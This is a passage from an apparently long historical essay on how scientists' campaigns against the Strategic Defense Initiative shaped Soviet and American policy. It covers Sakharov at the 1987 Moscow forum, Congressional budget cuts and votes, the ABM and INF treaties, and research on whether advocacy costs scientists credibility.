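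In the text he gave *Time*, Sakharov briefly addressed the fear of offensive weapons in space, although Westwick writes that he did not. He argued that warheads launched from orbit would be lighter than those on ground-based missiles of similar cost, and that lasers able to start fires from 100 kilometres or more would need to be extremely powerful and would not be very reliable.

Sakharov reported that Velikhov and Kokoshin "argued at length against some of my ideas". He did not say which ones, but according to von Hippel, Soviet strategists at the forum criticised him heavily for wanting to separate missile reductions from SDI. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but left out his objection to linking missile reductions to it.

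Velikhov's private views are harder to establish. In 1997 he told Spencer that linking the European missiles to SDI after Reykjavik had been a mistake that wasted half a year. He also said he had discussed the question with Gorbachev, who had at first opposed the link. But when she asked whether he had advised simply ignoring SDI, he said no. As an organiser of the forum and a Soviet official, he would have had to defend the package in public whatever he thought of it, so his opposition to Sakharov there is weak evidence of what he told Gorbachev.

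After the forum, von Hippel presented Sakharov's recommendations to Gorbachev and a large audience at the Kremlin. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memorandum urging the same change, mainly because of its likely effect on public opinion in Europe and the United States. The Politburo agreed on 26 February, and Gorbachev announced the new policy two days later. In *Perestroika* he wrote that his discussions with the forum's participants had made "a great impression" on him and that he had reported these discussions to the Politburo before it untied the package.

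This is unusually direct testimony from a leader about scientists' influence. But Gorbachev was writing partly for foreign readers and had reason to flatter the guests at his forum. Von Hippel, who gives the scientists considerable credit, was one of those guests. The KGB secretly recorded the conversation in Sakharov's apartment and sent Gorbachev a partial transcript. The underlined passages that von Hippel describes concern warheads, the share of Soviet warheads on silo-based missiles, and Sakharov's chances of travelling abroad. Von Hippel does not mention any underlining of the argument about the package.

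Gorbachev also did much less than Sakharov had asked, dropping the link to SDI only for European missiles when Sakharov had wanted it dropped for intercontinental missiles as well. SDI was meant mainly to stop intercontinental missiles, so Gorbachev could give up the European ones without relying on Sakharov's claim that a shield would fail against a smaller Soviet arsenal. According to Westwick, Moscow did not drop the link for intercontinental missiles until 1989. He calls the story that Sakharov freed Soviet leaders from their fear of SDI "mythology".

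Westwick cites the May 1987 launch of Skif-DM as further evidence that the fear lasted. This is less convincing, because engineers had largely finished the spacecraft by the autumn of 1986. Podvig puts more weight on the cancelled experiments and concludes that Soviet leaders now cared more about an agreement than about matching SDI. He also thinks the countermeasure plans gave them the confidence to go ahead with reductions. On that reading, Velikhov and his colleagues helped make the policy change safe, Sakharov made the public case for it, and Yakovlev gave Gorbachev a political reason to act that month.

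### Why Sakharov is the closer counterpart

Velikhov was a poor example of a dissenter, because his government agreed with his public attacks on SDI. His American equivalent would have been a physicist who advised Reagan in private and criticised Soviet weapons in public, and nobody would have expected the White House to deny such a person access.

Velikhov disagreed with powerful people in his own government over nuclear test monitoring, the treatment of Sakharov and how to respond to SDI. He argued inside the system and won some of these disputes. Matthew Evangelista of Cornell University attributes such successes to the centralised Soviet state, in which persuading one leader could be enough. Velikhov's efforts were more like Nitze's inside the Reagan administration than like a petition or a campus boycott.

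Sakharov's position was much closer to the American critics' position, though the Soviet state treated him far more harshly. He had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and in 1961 he privately asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to continue a moratorium on nuclear tests, but Khrushchev refused. After foreign newspapers and publishers printed Sakharov's 1968 essay on peace and intellectual freedom, the authorities barred him from weapons work. In 1980, after he denounced the invasion of Afghanistan, they exiled him to the closed city of Gorky, where they force-fed him during hunger strikes. Von Hippel reports that Sakharov suffered three heart attacks under the strain.

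His case shows that Soviet scientists as a group did not have easier access to their leaders than American scientists had to theirs. The authorities punished him for his views on weapons, but also for defending political prisoners and demanding civil liberties. No American opponent of SDI faced anything comparable.

After Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986, a member of the leadership told Velikhov that Sakharov had all his rights back except permission to travel abroad. Velikhov says he was furious and complained to Gorbachev, who appointed a commission to consider the question. It recommended letting Sakharov travel, and he visited the United States for the first time at the end of 1988. In January of that year he had met Gorbachev and given him a list of political prisoners he wanted released.

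## Budgets, votes and treaties: what the opposition changed

Scientists who could not persuade the White House could still appeal to Congress, which decided every year how much money SDI would get. Congress gave the Pentagon about three quarters of what Reagan requested for the programme for fiscal years 1985 to 1989. It also wrote two of the critics' main tests into law and kept SDI within the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. Senators quoted scientists when they argued for cuts, but they also had a deficit to reduce and other weapons to pay for. The opposition failed to stop the Euromissiles, and the first American missiles arrived on schedule in 1983. Historians still dispute whether protest helped remove them four years later.

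### What Reagan asked for and what Congress gave

The requests and appropriations below come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. The last column, from AIP, shows what the Pentagon had planned to request for missile defence before Reagan's speech. All figures are in billions of dollars and exclude Energy Department funding. An American fiscal year begins the previous October, so Congress debated the 1987 budget in 1986.

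| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Cut | Planned before the speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Total | 20.0 | 14.7 | 5.3 | 11.2 |

Other published figures differ, mostly because they include money for the Energy Department, whose weapons laboratories worked on the X-ray laser and other parts of SDI. For 1987 the Pentagon requested $4.8 billion and the Energy Department about $0.6 billion. Reagan therefore spoke of $5.4 billion in a radio address (Los Angeles Times, 1986), and AIP's article gave $5.35 billion. Congress granted the Pentagon about $3.2 billion and the Energy Department about $0.3 billion, or $3.5 billion in all.

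Congress cut the 1987 request by about a third, with or without the Energy Department's share. Scribner compared the Pentagon's request of $4.8 billion with the two departments' combined grant of $3.5 billion, which made the cut look like little more than a quarter. The same confusion arises with the 1988 request, which Hale (1987), testifying for the Congressional Budget Office, put at $5.2 billion for the Pentagon and $5.8 billion with the Energy Department.

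Congress's small cut to the 1989 request understates how far funding fell below the original plan. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Hildreth 1987), a briefing for members of Congress, listed a planned Pentagon request of $6.3 billion for that year. By February 1988, with Frank Carlucci as Secretary of Defense, the administration was asking for only $4.5 billion. Congress gave less than 60 per cent of the amount originally planned, but the administration had made most of the reduction itself, presumably because it expected Congress to refuse the larger sum.

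In the official figures, Congress never cut a request by more than about a third, but some accounts exaggerate the cuts. Peter Pry writes in a Defense Threat Reduction Agency history (2010) that Congress "regularly halved" the requests, from $28 billion to $13 billion over five years.

SDI's Pentagon funding also kept growing. It nearly doubled in 1986, then rose by about 16, 12 and 3 per cent, and Congress did not cut it until Reagan had left office. By AIP's figures, Congress gave $3.5 billion more over the five years than the Pentagon had planned to request before the speech. SDIO put those earlier plans higher, at $15 to 18 billion including the Energy Department. Congress appropriated roughly $16 billion for both departments, so by SDIO's estimate it held SDI to about what the government would have requested without the initiative.

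### The reasons members of Congress gave

In early 1985, opponents of SDI could argue for cutting it on budgetary grounds, without relying on technical objections. The Congressional Budget Office had found that by the end of February, five months into the fiscal year, the program had spent only 2.5 per cent of its 1985 money. Representative Norman Dicks, a Democrat from Washington state, told the Los Angeles Times (*Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*) that opponents would use this finding to make SDI a prime target for reducing the deficit.

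UCS launched its newspaper and television campaign on 30 May. In June the Senate rejected four proposals for deeper cuts than its committee had recommended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rejects 'Star Wars' Cuts*. Senator Albert Gore's proposal for $2.5 billion lost by 59 votes to 36, and Senator John Kerry's for $1.4 billion by 78 to 21. The campaign was too new for these votes to be a fair test of it, but they show how far most senators were from the scientists. In the Cornell survey, 60 per cent of the Academy members who replied wanted to spend $1.5 billion a year or less, close to the amount Kerry proposed.

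Congress adopted the critics' two main tests that year: a defence should survive an attack, and expanding it should cost less than overcoming it. Nitze had already made both tests administration policy. According to Hildreth, the 1986 defence authorisation act barred deployment unless the president certified that a system met them. Weinberger and Abrahamson then tried to replace the cost test with a looser test of "affordability". Pry complains that critics could always imagine some cheap countermeasure, real or not, and so block deployment for ever. That was a risk, but the law left certification to the president, who was unlikely to accept the critics' claims without question.

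The technical doubts were more prominent in 1986. In May, 49 senators, including nine Republicans, signed a letter objecting that "budget growth in SDI has outpaced the progress in technology", as AIP reported. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee cut the 1987 request, and its members told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that they did so because of tight budgets and lawmakers' growing scepticism about whether SDI was feasible.

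Money was tight partly because of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required cuts across the government to reduce the deficit. Reagan could protect programmes he favoured for 1986, and he spared SDI, but he did not have this power for 1987. SDI therefore became more exposed to deficit cuts in the same year that the boycotters announced 6,500 signatures and the laboratory scientists published their Open Letter. Reagan had also asked for a billion dollars more than the year before. The timing of the deeper cut fits each of these explanations.

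The Senate votes that August were extremely close. *Key Vote 99th Congress > Senate > Vote 557*, a roll-call database entry from Voteview, records that Louisiana Democrat Bennett Johnston's proposal to reduce SDI to $3.24 billion lost by 50 votes to 49. A milder cut, to $3.56 billion, failed by 49 to 50, according to Voteview. A week later the House voted 239 to 176 to reduce the Pentagon's share to $2.85 billion (Voteview lists the Energy Department's cut separately). The two chambers settled on $3.2 billion, almost exactly what Johnston had proposed.

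The House would not go much further. It rejected a limit of $1 billion by 302 to 114, according to Voteview. Most representatives evidently wanted to slow the programme without reducing it to a token effort. This position was close to what the Open Letter had requested and to the views of the physicists in the Hart survey, who favoured laboratory research but opposed deployment, though it was also a natural compromise for politicians who had read neither.

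Democrats won control of the Senate in November 1986, and avowed opponents of SDI defeated some of its supporters, but the change of control explains little about SDI's funding. Congress cut $1.6 billion from the request in both the last year of the Republican Senate and the first year of the Democratic one. The House, which Democrats had controlled throughout, had always voted for less than the Senate, and from 1987 the final figures were closer to the House's. In May 1988 the Democratic Senate set aside another proposed cut by 66 to 29, according to Voteview.

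The clearest appeal to scientists' authority came in September 1987, when Johnston tried to cut SDI's 1988 authorisation from $4.5 billion to $3.7 billion. He was targeting the kinetic kill vehicle, a rocket that would be stationed in space and destroy missiles by hitting them. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush's Vote Averts Senate Cut in 'Star Wars' Funding* reports Johnston saying that most reputable scientists, including some who worked for the Pentagon, had discredited the idea. Senator Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, cited 36 opponents in the National Academy of Sciences and described the dispute as "36 to 1" against a president who had been an actor. It is unclear where he got this number, since UCS had claimed 700 Academy members two years earlier.

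Supporters of SDI did not cite rival scientists in the published exchange. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, asked how anyone could answer the critics' questions without doing the research. Senator John Warner of Virginia thought a cut would weaken American negotiators just as they were making progress. Vice President George Bush broke a 50–50 tie to defeat Johnston's proposed cut. As in 1986, the vote made little difference to the final budget, because the House had approved only $3.1 billion and Congress appropriated $3.6 billion.

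Johnston himself used scientific advice selectively. He wanted SDIO to concentrate on lasers instead of rockets, although that spring the Physical Society had concluded that lasers needed at least another decade of research. A year later, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988), he said SDI had been "characterized by hype and flimflam" and wanted any extra defence money to go to conventional forces.

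SDI threatened the funding of other weapons programmes. Hale told a House committee in March 1987 that the SDI request was more than twice the size of the next largest published research request and nearly as large as the army's whole research budget. Reagan's plans would raise SDI's share of the Pentagon's research money from 9 per cent in 1987 to 23 per cent in 1992, while the total barely grew. A senator could therefore vote against SDI to protect money for tanks or aircraft, without having an opinion on whether SDI would work.

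The Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings in Congress, shows that the scientists' arguments reached members. Its 1986 index, *Weapons*, lists biographies of several Open Letter organisers under 19 June 1986, the day they released the letter. It also lists a UCS analysis of Soviet missile defence and an article on SDI's software problems. The Physical Society's report went into the Record on 20 May 1987, according to the Record's *Space Policy*. But members can put almost anything into the Record, and SDI's supporters also used it, entering articles such as "U.S. Can Build a Pinpoint Strategic Defense Now".

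A historian can use such records to establish when Congress made a cut, how large it was and which arguments members chose to use in public, but not whose argument decided a vote. Bumpers might have opposed SDI anyway and found the Academy members useful. The best evidence would be senators' own explanations of why they changed their votes, but none are known. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* claims that both chambers "particularly responded to the technical expertise of scientists" on SDI, but does not name a vote that this expertise changed.

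The scientists probably made it easier to vote for cuts. A member who wanted to save money could cite Nobel laureates and avoid looking weak on defence. This would have mattered most in the Senate of 1986, where one or two votes separated the sides, and least in the House, where the majority for a large cut was 63. The influence was modest, but the boycotters had hoped for something like it when they set out to deny SDI their prestige.

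The cuts may also have encouraged a shift towards kinetic weapons, which the critics had not wanted. Abrahamson argued that with less money he could not support both early research and expensive tests of more developed weapons. Hale found that kinetic weapons, which could be ready sooner, rose from 38 per cent of SDI's weapons money in 1984 to 46 per cent in 1987. SDIO had another reason to favour them, because it needed something to show by the early 1990s. The space-based rockets among these weapons could have brought a conflict with the ABM Treaty closer. In 1988 Congress tried to reverse the trend, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that negotiators from the two chambers had demanded more long-term research and reduced the work on space-based rockets.

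### Senator Nunn and the ABM Treaty

Democratic control of the Senate mattered more in the ABM Treaty dispute, because it made Sam Nunn of Georgia chairman of the Armed Services Committee. The administration had announced its broad interpretation of the treaty in October 1985 without consulting Congress. Reagan was still keeping SDI within the narrower interpretation but could have changed his mind at any time.

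In March 1987 Nunn gave the Senate a long analysis of the evidence, which the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's history quotes. He examined what officials had told senators before they approved the treaty in 1972, how the two governments had behaved since, and the negotiating record, and concluded that the administration was wrong on all three. He also argued on constitutional grounds that the Senate consents to a treaty based on what the president's officials say it means, so its consent would be worth very little if a later president could change that meaning alone.

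People who disagreed about SDI could all use this argument. A senator could believe that lasers would one day stop Soviet missiles and still object to a president rewriting a treaty. Nunn himself was open to missile defence and still supported "some kind of a limited system" in 1989 (Los Angeles Times, 1989). But he did not win over many Republicans. They blocked the defence bill for four months because it contained a testing limit written by Nunn and Senator Carl Levin of Michigan. When the Senate approved the limit by 58 to 38 in September 1987, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that senators had mostly voted with their parties.

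Reagan threatened to veto the bill. Nunn replied that he would then vote for even less money for SDI, and said in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to Limit Testing of 'Star Wars' System* that if the administration insisted on "a blank check", Congress had lost the power of the purse. Congress later forbade spending on tests, or on equipment for tests, that would violate the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. Wallop complained in 1989 that such limits had confined SDI so much that it probably could not reach a decision on full-scale development. He may have overstated Congress's role, since the technology was also late and SDIO had less money than it had planned for.

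Scientists had a smaller part in this dispute than in the one over money because the question was what two governments had agreed in 1972, and physicists had no special authority on that unless they had been involved. Pugwash's committee condemned the broad reading three months after Nunn's analysis, too late to have prompted it. Harold Brown, the physicist and former Secretary of Defense, argued in AIP's article that the technology for Reagan's shield was unlikely to be available until well into the twenty-first century, so laboratory research could continue for years without breaking the treaty. If he was right, Nunn was asking the administration to give up very little for the time being.

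### What brought about the INF Treaty

Congress supported the Euromissiles much more than SDI. Pry writes that Congress gave the administration everything it wanted for the Pershing II and cruise missiles. The protests had more effect in Europe, where the Dutch government put off its decision on deployment until 1985, but NATO deployed the missiles elsewhere, so the protesters did not get what they had demanded in 1983.

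Lawrence Wittner argues in Boston Review that they nevertheless helped to produce the INF Treaty. His case begins with the zero option, Reagan's proposal in November 1981 to cancel the American missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. Reagan later wrote that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". On the night Reagan announced it, Richard Burt of the State Department told Mary Kaldor, a British peace campaigner, that officials had taken the idea from the protesters' banners. Weinberger had feared that the Soviets might accept the proposal, but agreed to it because it would put them on the defensive.

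Wittner then traces the pressure through allied governments, which feared their own voters and insisted on serious negotiations, and through Congress, which would not pay for all the new long-range missiles Reagan wanted. That refusal made a treaty more attractive to officials such as Shultz. In 1984 Reagan's campaign strategists considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability". When Gorbachev separated the issues in the package in February 1987, he told the Politburo that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Washington could hardly reject its own proposal after defending it for years, and Shultz thought doing so would be "political dynamite".

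Much of this comes from officials who had disliked the protesters, so it is good evidence that protest influenced what the administration offered. It is weaker evidence about the result. Some of the same officials had expected the Soviet government to reject the zero option, which it did, and by March 1983 Shultz had persuaded Reagan to propose equal numbers of missiles instead. Protest's influence on the offer does not explain why the Soviet government accepted in 1987 what it had rejected in 1981.

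Those who credit the deployments answer that in 1981 the United States was offering to give up missiles it had not yet built in exchange for missiles the Soviet Union had already deployed. After 1983 it had something to trade. At a House hearing in 1984, which Pry quotes, Representative Gerald Solomon described a Soviet general telling him at a reception that Moscow could never agree to a single American missile, but "once you have deployed, then we can negotiate." Solomon told this story more than three years before the treaty, so he could not have shaped it to fit the outcome, but it is still only his account of the conversation.

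The timing fits this explanation only loosely. The deployments first led the Soviet delegation to walk out, and Moscow accepted the zero option only after Gorbachev had come to power and spent more than a year tying a deal on the missiles to SDI. A different Soviet leader might have answered the Pershing IIs with more missiles, as Andropov had begun to do.

Fischer puts more weight on Reagan himself. Reagan told reporters at his first press conference, in January 1981, that he wanted actual reductions in nuclear weapons. That year he also drafted a letter to Brezhnev about a world without them, but his Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, persuaded him not to send it. By Fischer's account, Reagan called for abolishing nuclear weapons about 150 times as president. Wittner accepts that Reagan had qualms about nuclear weapons, but thinks his anticommunism outweighed those qualms until public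 pressure changed his priorities.

Reagan's convictions are most useful for explaining why he finally signed the treaty. By 1987 the British and West German governments were hostile to it, Senator Robert Dole accused the president of forcing it on the allies, and Shultz reported that the real opposition came from Republicans. If Reagan had proposed the zero option only for publicity, he could have used this opposition as a reason to delay. He also had a political motive to sign. The Nation notes that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran and aid to Nicaraguan rebels, had badly weakened him, and that more than 80 per cent of Americans approved of the treaty.

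These explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they apply to different stages. Protest helped to produce the American offer to remove every missile on both sides, which Washington might never have made otherwise. The deployments then gave Moscow a reason to want the offer. If the protesters had stopped the deployments in 1983, the Soviet Union might well have kept many of its SS-20s. Gorbachev and Reagan each had to overrule or disappoint people on his own side to accept the agreement.

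Wittner's evidence is mostly about mass movements, voters and frightened governments, and very little of it concerns scientists. The scientists' most direct contribution was at the Moscow forum of February 1987, where Sakharov argued for untying the Soviet negotiating package, which linked missile cuts to limits on SDI, two weeks before Gorbachev untied it.

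## Theory and experiments on whether advocacy costs scientists credibility

Two experiments suggest that scientists can argue for most policies without losing Americans' trust, but that Americans lose trust in a scientific journal that endorses the presidential candidate they oppose. One tested a climate scientist's Facebook posts and the other tested *Nature*'s support for Joe Biden. Neither included people like Keyworth or Hicks, who had a programme to defend and influence over research money. Theories of expert advice fit their situation better. Two of the three considered here suggest that the critics' campaigning mattered less than whether anyone in power wanted advice and could act on it.

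### Advocates and brokers

The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves their use to others. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a single choice, while an honest broker sets out a wide range of choices and leaves the decision to politicians. Pielke accepted advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objected to scientists who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

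If officials care about these roles, a supporter of SDI should trust a physicist who campaigns against it less than one who only answers a technical question, because the supporter cannot tell how much the campaigner's preference has shaped the calculations. Jastrow suspected the UCS panel of this kind of bias.

SDIO's behaviour fits this fairly well. The office gave far more credence to the Physical Society's study group, which took no position on policy, than to the signers of the campus pledge. But the group had other advantages besides its silence on policy, and SDIO kept its schedule anyway.

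Garwin is harder to fit into Pielke's scheme, because he campaigned against SDI and still advised the State Department on orbiting lasers in 1986. He gave that advice as an arbiter, and the department had asked the National Academy's committee for it rather than Garwin himself, which may have made him easier to accept.

An honest broker also needs a decision-maker who is still weighing the options. Reagan had committed to missile defence before most physicists knew he was considering it, so even a fair list of alternatives would have come too late.

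### Whether the government wanted advice

Peter Haas, another political scientist, made the government's need for advice central to his theory of "epistemic communities". His *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on them defines these communities as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of valid knowledge and a policy aim. Members may openly favour a policy. They gain influence partly by showing that some policies will not work, which narrows the range of options that an honest broker would try to widen.

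Governments turn to such networks when they are uncertain, often after a crisis has upset their routines. The experts can explain causes, warn of side effects and help a government work out its own interests. Haas also allowed that leaders may consult experts for more political reasons, to justify a policy they have already chosen or to share the blame if it fails. Reagan's request in 1983 somewhat resembled this, since he asked scientists how to build a shield after deciding that the country should try.

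On the main technical question, the critics came close to the shared belief that Haas requires. Most physicists in the Hart survey expected effective Soviet countermeasures. They were more divided over policy, and some physicists defended the programme publicly, as the title of Physics Today's *Some Physicists Speak Out in Favor of Star Wars Research* (1986) indicates. Haas observed that when experts split into factions, politicians tend to settle the question on political grounds. The administration had Teller, Jastrow and Seitz on its side, so it could always cite an eminent physicist.

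Division among experts does not fully explain the critics' failure, however. Adler (1992) traced the origins of the ABM Treaty to American arms control experts and concluded that these experts were several factions with some common ground against their rivals. If those factions could help produce a treaty in 1972, some disagreement among physicists need not have caused the critics to fail in 1983.

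The other condition, that a government be uncertain enough to seek advice, better explains who listened. Reagan had made up his mind about SDI, but sceptics got a hearing in Congress, which had to vote on the money, and in the State Department, which was unsure how to interpret Soviet fears.

Haas also proposed a test to distinguish an epistemic community from an interest group. If new evidence undermined its beliefs about causes, an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. UCS corrected its satellite figures and kept campaigning, which looks like interest-group behaviour, but its main objections to SDI hardly depended on those figures. The test is difficult to apply to people with several arguments, because they can always call the refuted one unimportant.

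According to Haas, studies of American science policy had found that scientists had at best a slight and passing influence. The SDI critics' modest effect on Congress was therefore fairly ordinary, so it is poor evidence that their campaigning had discredited them.

In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that the concept had hardly evolved since 1992 and that most researchers had applied it narrowly to scientists, usually one case at a time. Single cases are a weak basis for predicting when experts will fail, especially if scholars are more likely to notice the communities that succeed.

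### Open and closed governments

A third explanation focuses on how a state makes decisions. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas Do Not Float Freely*, argued that outsiders need a way into the political system and then allies strong enough to change policy. In Washington, where Congress, the departments and the White House share power, outsiders can usually find someone to listen. But they need a broad coalition to change policy, and because coalitions shift, they may soon lose what they have gained. In the Soviet Union, outsiders had to reach a top leadership that was already sympathetic, but if they did, policy could change quickly.

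Risse-Kappen's main example is "common security", the idea that neither side can be secure unless the other feels secure too. A commission under Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, published a report on it in 1982. One member, Georgii Arbatov, later advised Gorbachev, who used very similar language at a party congress in February 1986. The idea reached Soviet policy in less than four years, but peace researchers and Social Democrats needed about ten to win general acceptance for it in West Germany. Outsiders there found it harder to get a hearing than in Washington, where the idea never caught on, but once they were heard they could rely on strong parties.

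In 1984 Pugwash set up a working group on conventional forces, where Andrei Kokoshin regularly met West European researchers who wanted armies that could defend but not invade. Kokoshin became a leading advocate of this idea in Moscow, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced large unilateral troop cuts. Pugwash may therefore have had more influence in Moscow than in Washington. But Risse-Kappen's evidence consists largely of contacts and similar wording, and he acknowledges that Gorbachev may have cited Western thinkers to make his own views look legitimate. The Soviet Union's economic troubles also gave Gorbachev a reason to cut the army.

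Risse-Kappen attributes the American arms controllers' loss of influence to the hard-liners who took office with Reagan, two years before there was an SDI for scientists to oppose. His account fits the order of events inside the White House. The nuclear freeze movement and pressure from European allies then helped the experts regain influence, mostly through Congress, and strengthened moderates such as Shultz and Nitze against Weinberger.

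Two disputes from the same years show how much scientists' success depended on political allies. Scientists who wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty had the support of Senator Nunn, much of Congress and the European governments, and the treaty survived. Scientists who wanted a nuclear test ban also had strong technical evidence, since seismographs in Kazakhstan had shown that outsiders could check for tests. The House voted for a one-year moratorium in the autumn of 1986, but the administration, the Republicans and leading Democrats, including Nunn, defeated it.

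Some of the same organisations campaigned in both disputes, and Nunn was on the winning side each time, so the scientists' reputation is unlikely to explain the different outcomes. Risse-Kappen himself doubts that the arms controllers were the most important actors even where they succeeded.

This suggests a different view of public campaigning than Pielke's roles do. A newspaper advertisement may make an official who supports SDI less likely to trust a physicist, but it may also help the physicist find allies in Congress. That is a bad trade for a trusted White House adviser, but scientists whom the White House had already stopped consulting had much less to lose.

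In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Matthew Evangelista compared how a transnational network of disarmament supporters fared in the Soviet Union before and after 1989. He found that the network had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989 the political system opened up, and the network became freer to promote its ideas but less able to get the government to adopt them.

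Velikhov's experience fits these dates, since he lost contact with Gorbachev in the last two years of Gorbachev's rule. But Velikhov blamed Gorbachev's turn to the right, and the timing is consistent with either explanation.

The Soviet record on missile defence also supports this theory less than Evangelista's summary suggests. In 1985 the government was highly centralised and had a new leader open to advice, yet it chose the weapons ministries' plan over the scientists'. Centralisation kept outsiders away from the leader, but advisers like Velikhov still had to compete with other insiders for his agreement.

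### How the boycotters combined science and politics

Scientists in an open system have to persuade both experts and voters, and the language that suits one audience may alienate the other. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology, studied this problem in *Discursive Choices*, an article on the campus boycott. She argues that the boycotters moved between scientific and political language, which both helped and constrained them. They challenged the military's role in university research while presenting themselves in ways that existing institutions could accept.

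The boycott pledge combined technical judgement with political argument. In the text that the American Physical Society published, signers made their promise "as working scientists and engineers", called SDI a programme of "dubious scientific validity", and asked the public and Congress to oppose it. Kogut put the political reason first, writing that the "overriding reason" for the boycott was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely. He also made the technical claim that the programme offered only "imaginary protection".

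Replies to the boycott show that the signers were open to criticism whether they spoke scientifically or politically. Speaking as scientists drew attention that an ordinary petition would not have received, but Ionson could answer that most of them worked in the wrong fields. They could use political arguments to explain why they were refusing money immediately instead of waiting for research results, but Shultz had already objected that physicists were laymen in politics.

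The organisers at Illinois left out the pledge's paragraphs about lending a university's name to SDI. This made the pledge easier to sign, but those paragraphs best explained why a professor with doubts should refuse SDI money instead of taking it and saying what he thought.

Slayton's other work compares physicists with computer scientists. In *Speaking as scientists*, she finds that physicists described missile defence in terms of simple systems that obey physical laws, which gave them some common ground in their public disputes. Computer professionals described complex systems and the way people build them, and remained divided between theory and practice. She adds in *Disciplining Technopolitics* that physicists drew authority from idealised calculations, while computer experts appealed to common sense.

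Carter's and Parnas's arguments illustrate the difference. An opponent could rerun Carter's satellite calculation with different assumptions. Anyone who had worked with computers could understand Parnas's argument about untested software, but it gave no number to check. The lack of a number may have made it easier for SDIO's panel to answer Parnas with a different judgement about how to design the software. It did not make the critics less resented, since computer scientists angered Hicks more than any other group did.

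### What the experiments found

In a 2014 experiment published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested how advocacy affects a scientist's credibility. One of them described the design in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. The post varied between participants, from a plain report of a finding to a call for a particular policy.

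According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists than previously*, five of the six statements did not harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, concluded that scientists may want to avoid very specific proposals. But Wilson's call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants was also specific, and it did no detectable harm. Participants may have objected to nuclear power itself, or been surprised that a climate scientist recommended it.

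The experiment was also too small to rule out modest losses of credibility. If the researchers divided 1,200 people equally among six posts, each group had about 200. A comparison of two groups would be uncertain by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary) in either direction. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes a commentary by the climate scientist Simon Donner, who welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking of the consequences.

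Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied support for a candidate rather than a policy. In the summer of 2021, he recruited 4,260 American adults online and told half of them that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump in 2020. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. He analysed the 3,885 participants who preferred one of the two candidates. The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations.

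| Measure of trust | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

All four losses among Trump supporters were statistically significant, but only the first of the gains among Biden supporters was. Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. Among Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37 per cent asked for *Nature*'s article. Reading about the endorsement lowered that figure by 14 percentage points, even though the Delta variant was spreading at the time. *Nature* seems to have lost trust, and its endorsement had little or no effect on participants' opinions of the two candidates.

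Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) published a reproduction of Zhang's study through the Institute for Replication. A reproduction normally reanalyzes the original data, which can uncover errors in the analysis but cannot show whether new participants would react the same way.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Kotcher's scientist supported policies, whereas *Nature* endorsed a presidential candidate. Across all the participants Zhang analysed, the endorsement reduced confidence that American scientists are well informed, but only by about 0.02 standard deviations, because a small gain among Biden supporters offset most of the loss among Trump supporters. An experiment the size of Kotcher's could not have reliably detected even the loss among Trump supporters. For the SDI dispute, the reaction of people who disagreed with the scientists matters most.

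The campaigns against SDI fall between the situations tested in the two experiments. The UCS appeal, the pledge and the Open Letter asked for policies, as the scientist in Kotcher's experiment did. But SDI was Reagan's personal project, and McFarlane had treated the nuclear freeze, which UCS supported, as a threat to Reagan's re-election. An official could therefore have taken a technical appeal against SDI as opposition to the president.

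People may also want politicians to listen to scientists without wanting scientists in politics. In the German surveys reported in *An anchor in troubled times*, the share who thought political decisions should rest on science rose from 56 per cent in September 2019 to 81 per cent in April 2020. The 2019 survey asked about climate change and the 2020 survey about the coronavirus, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Agreement that scientists should stay out of politics also rose. Together, these answers fit Pielke's arbiter role better than his advocate role.

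### Applying the results to officials

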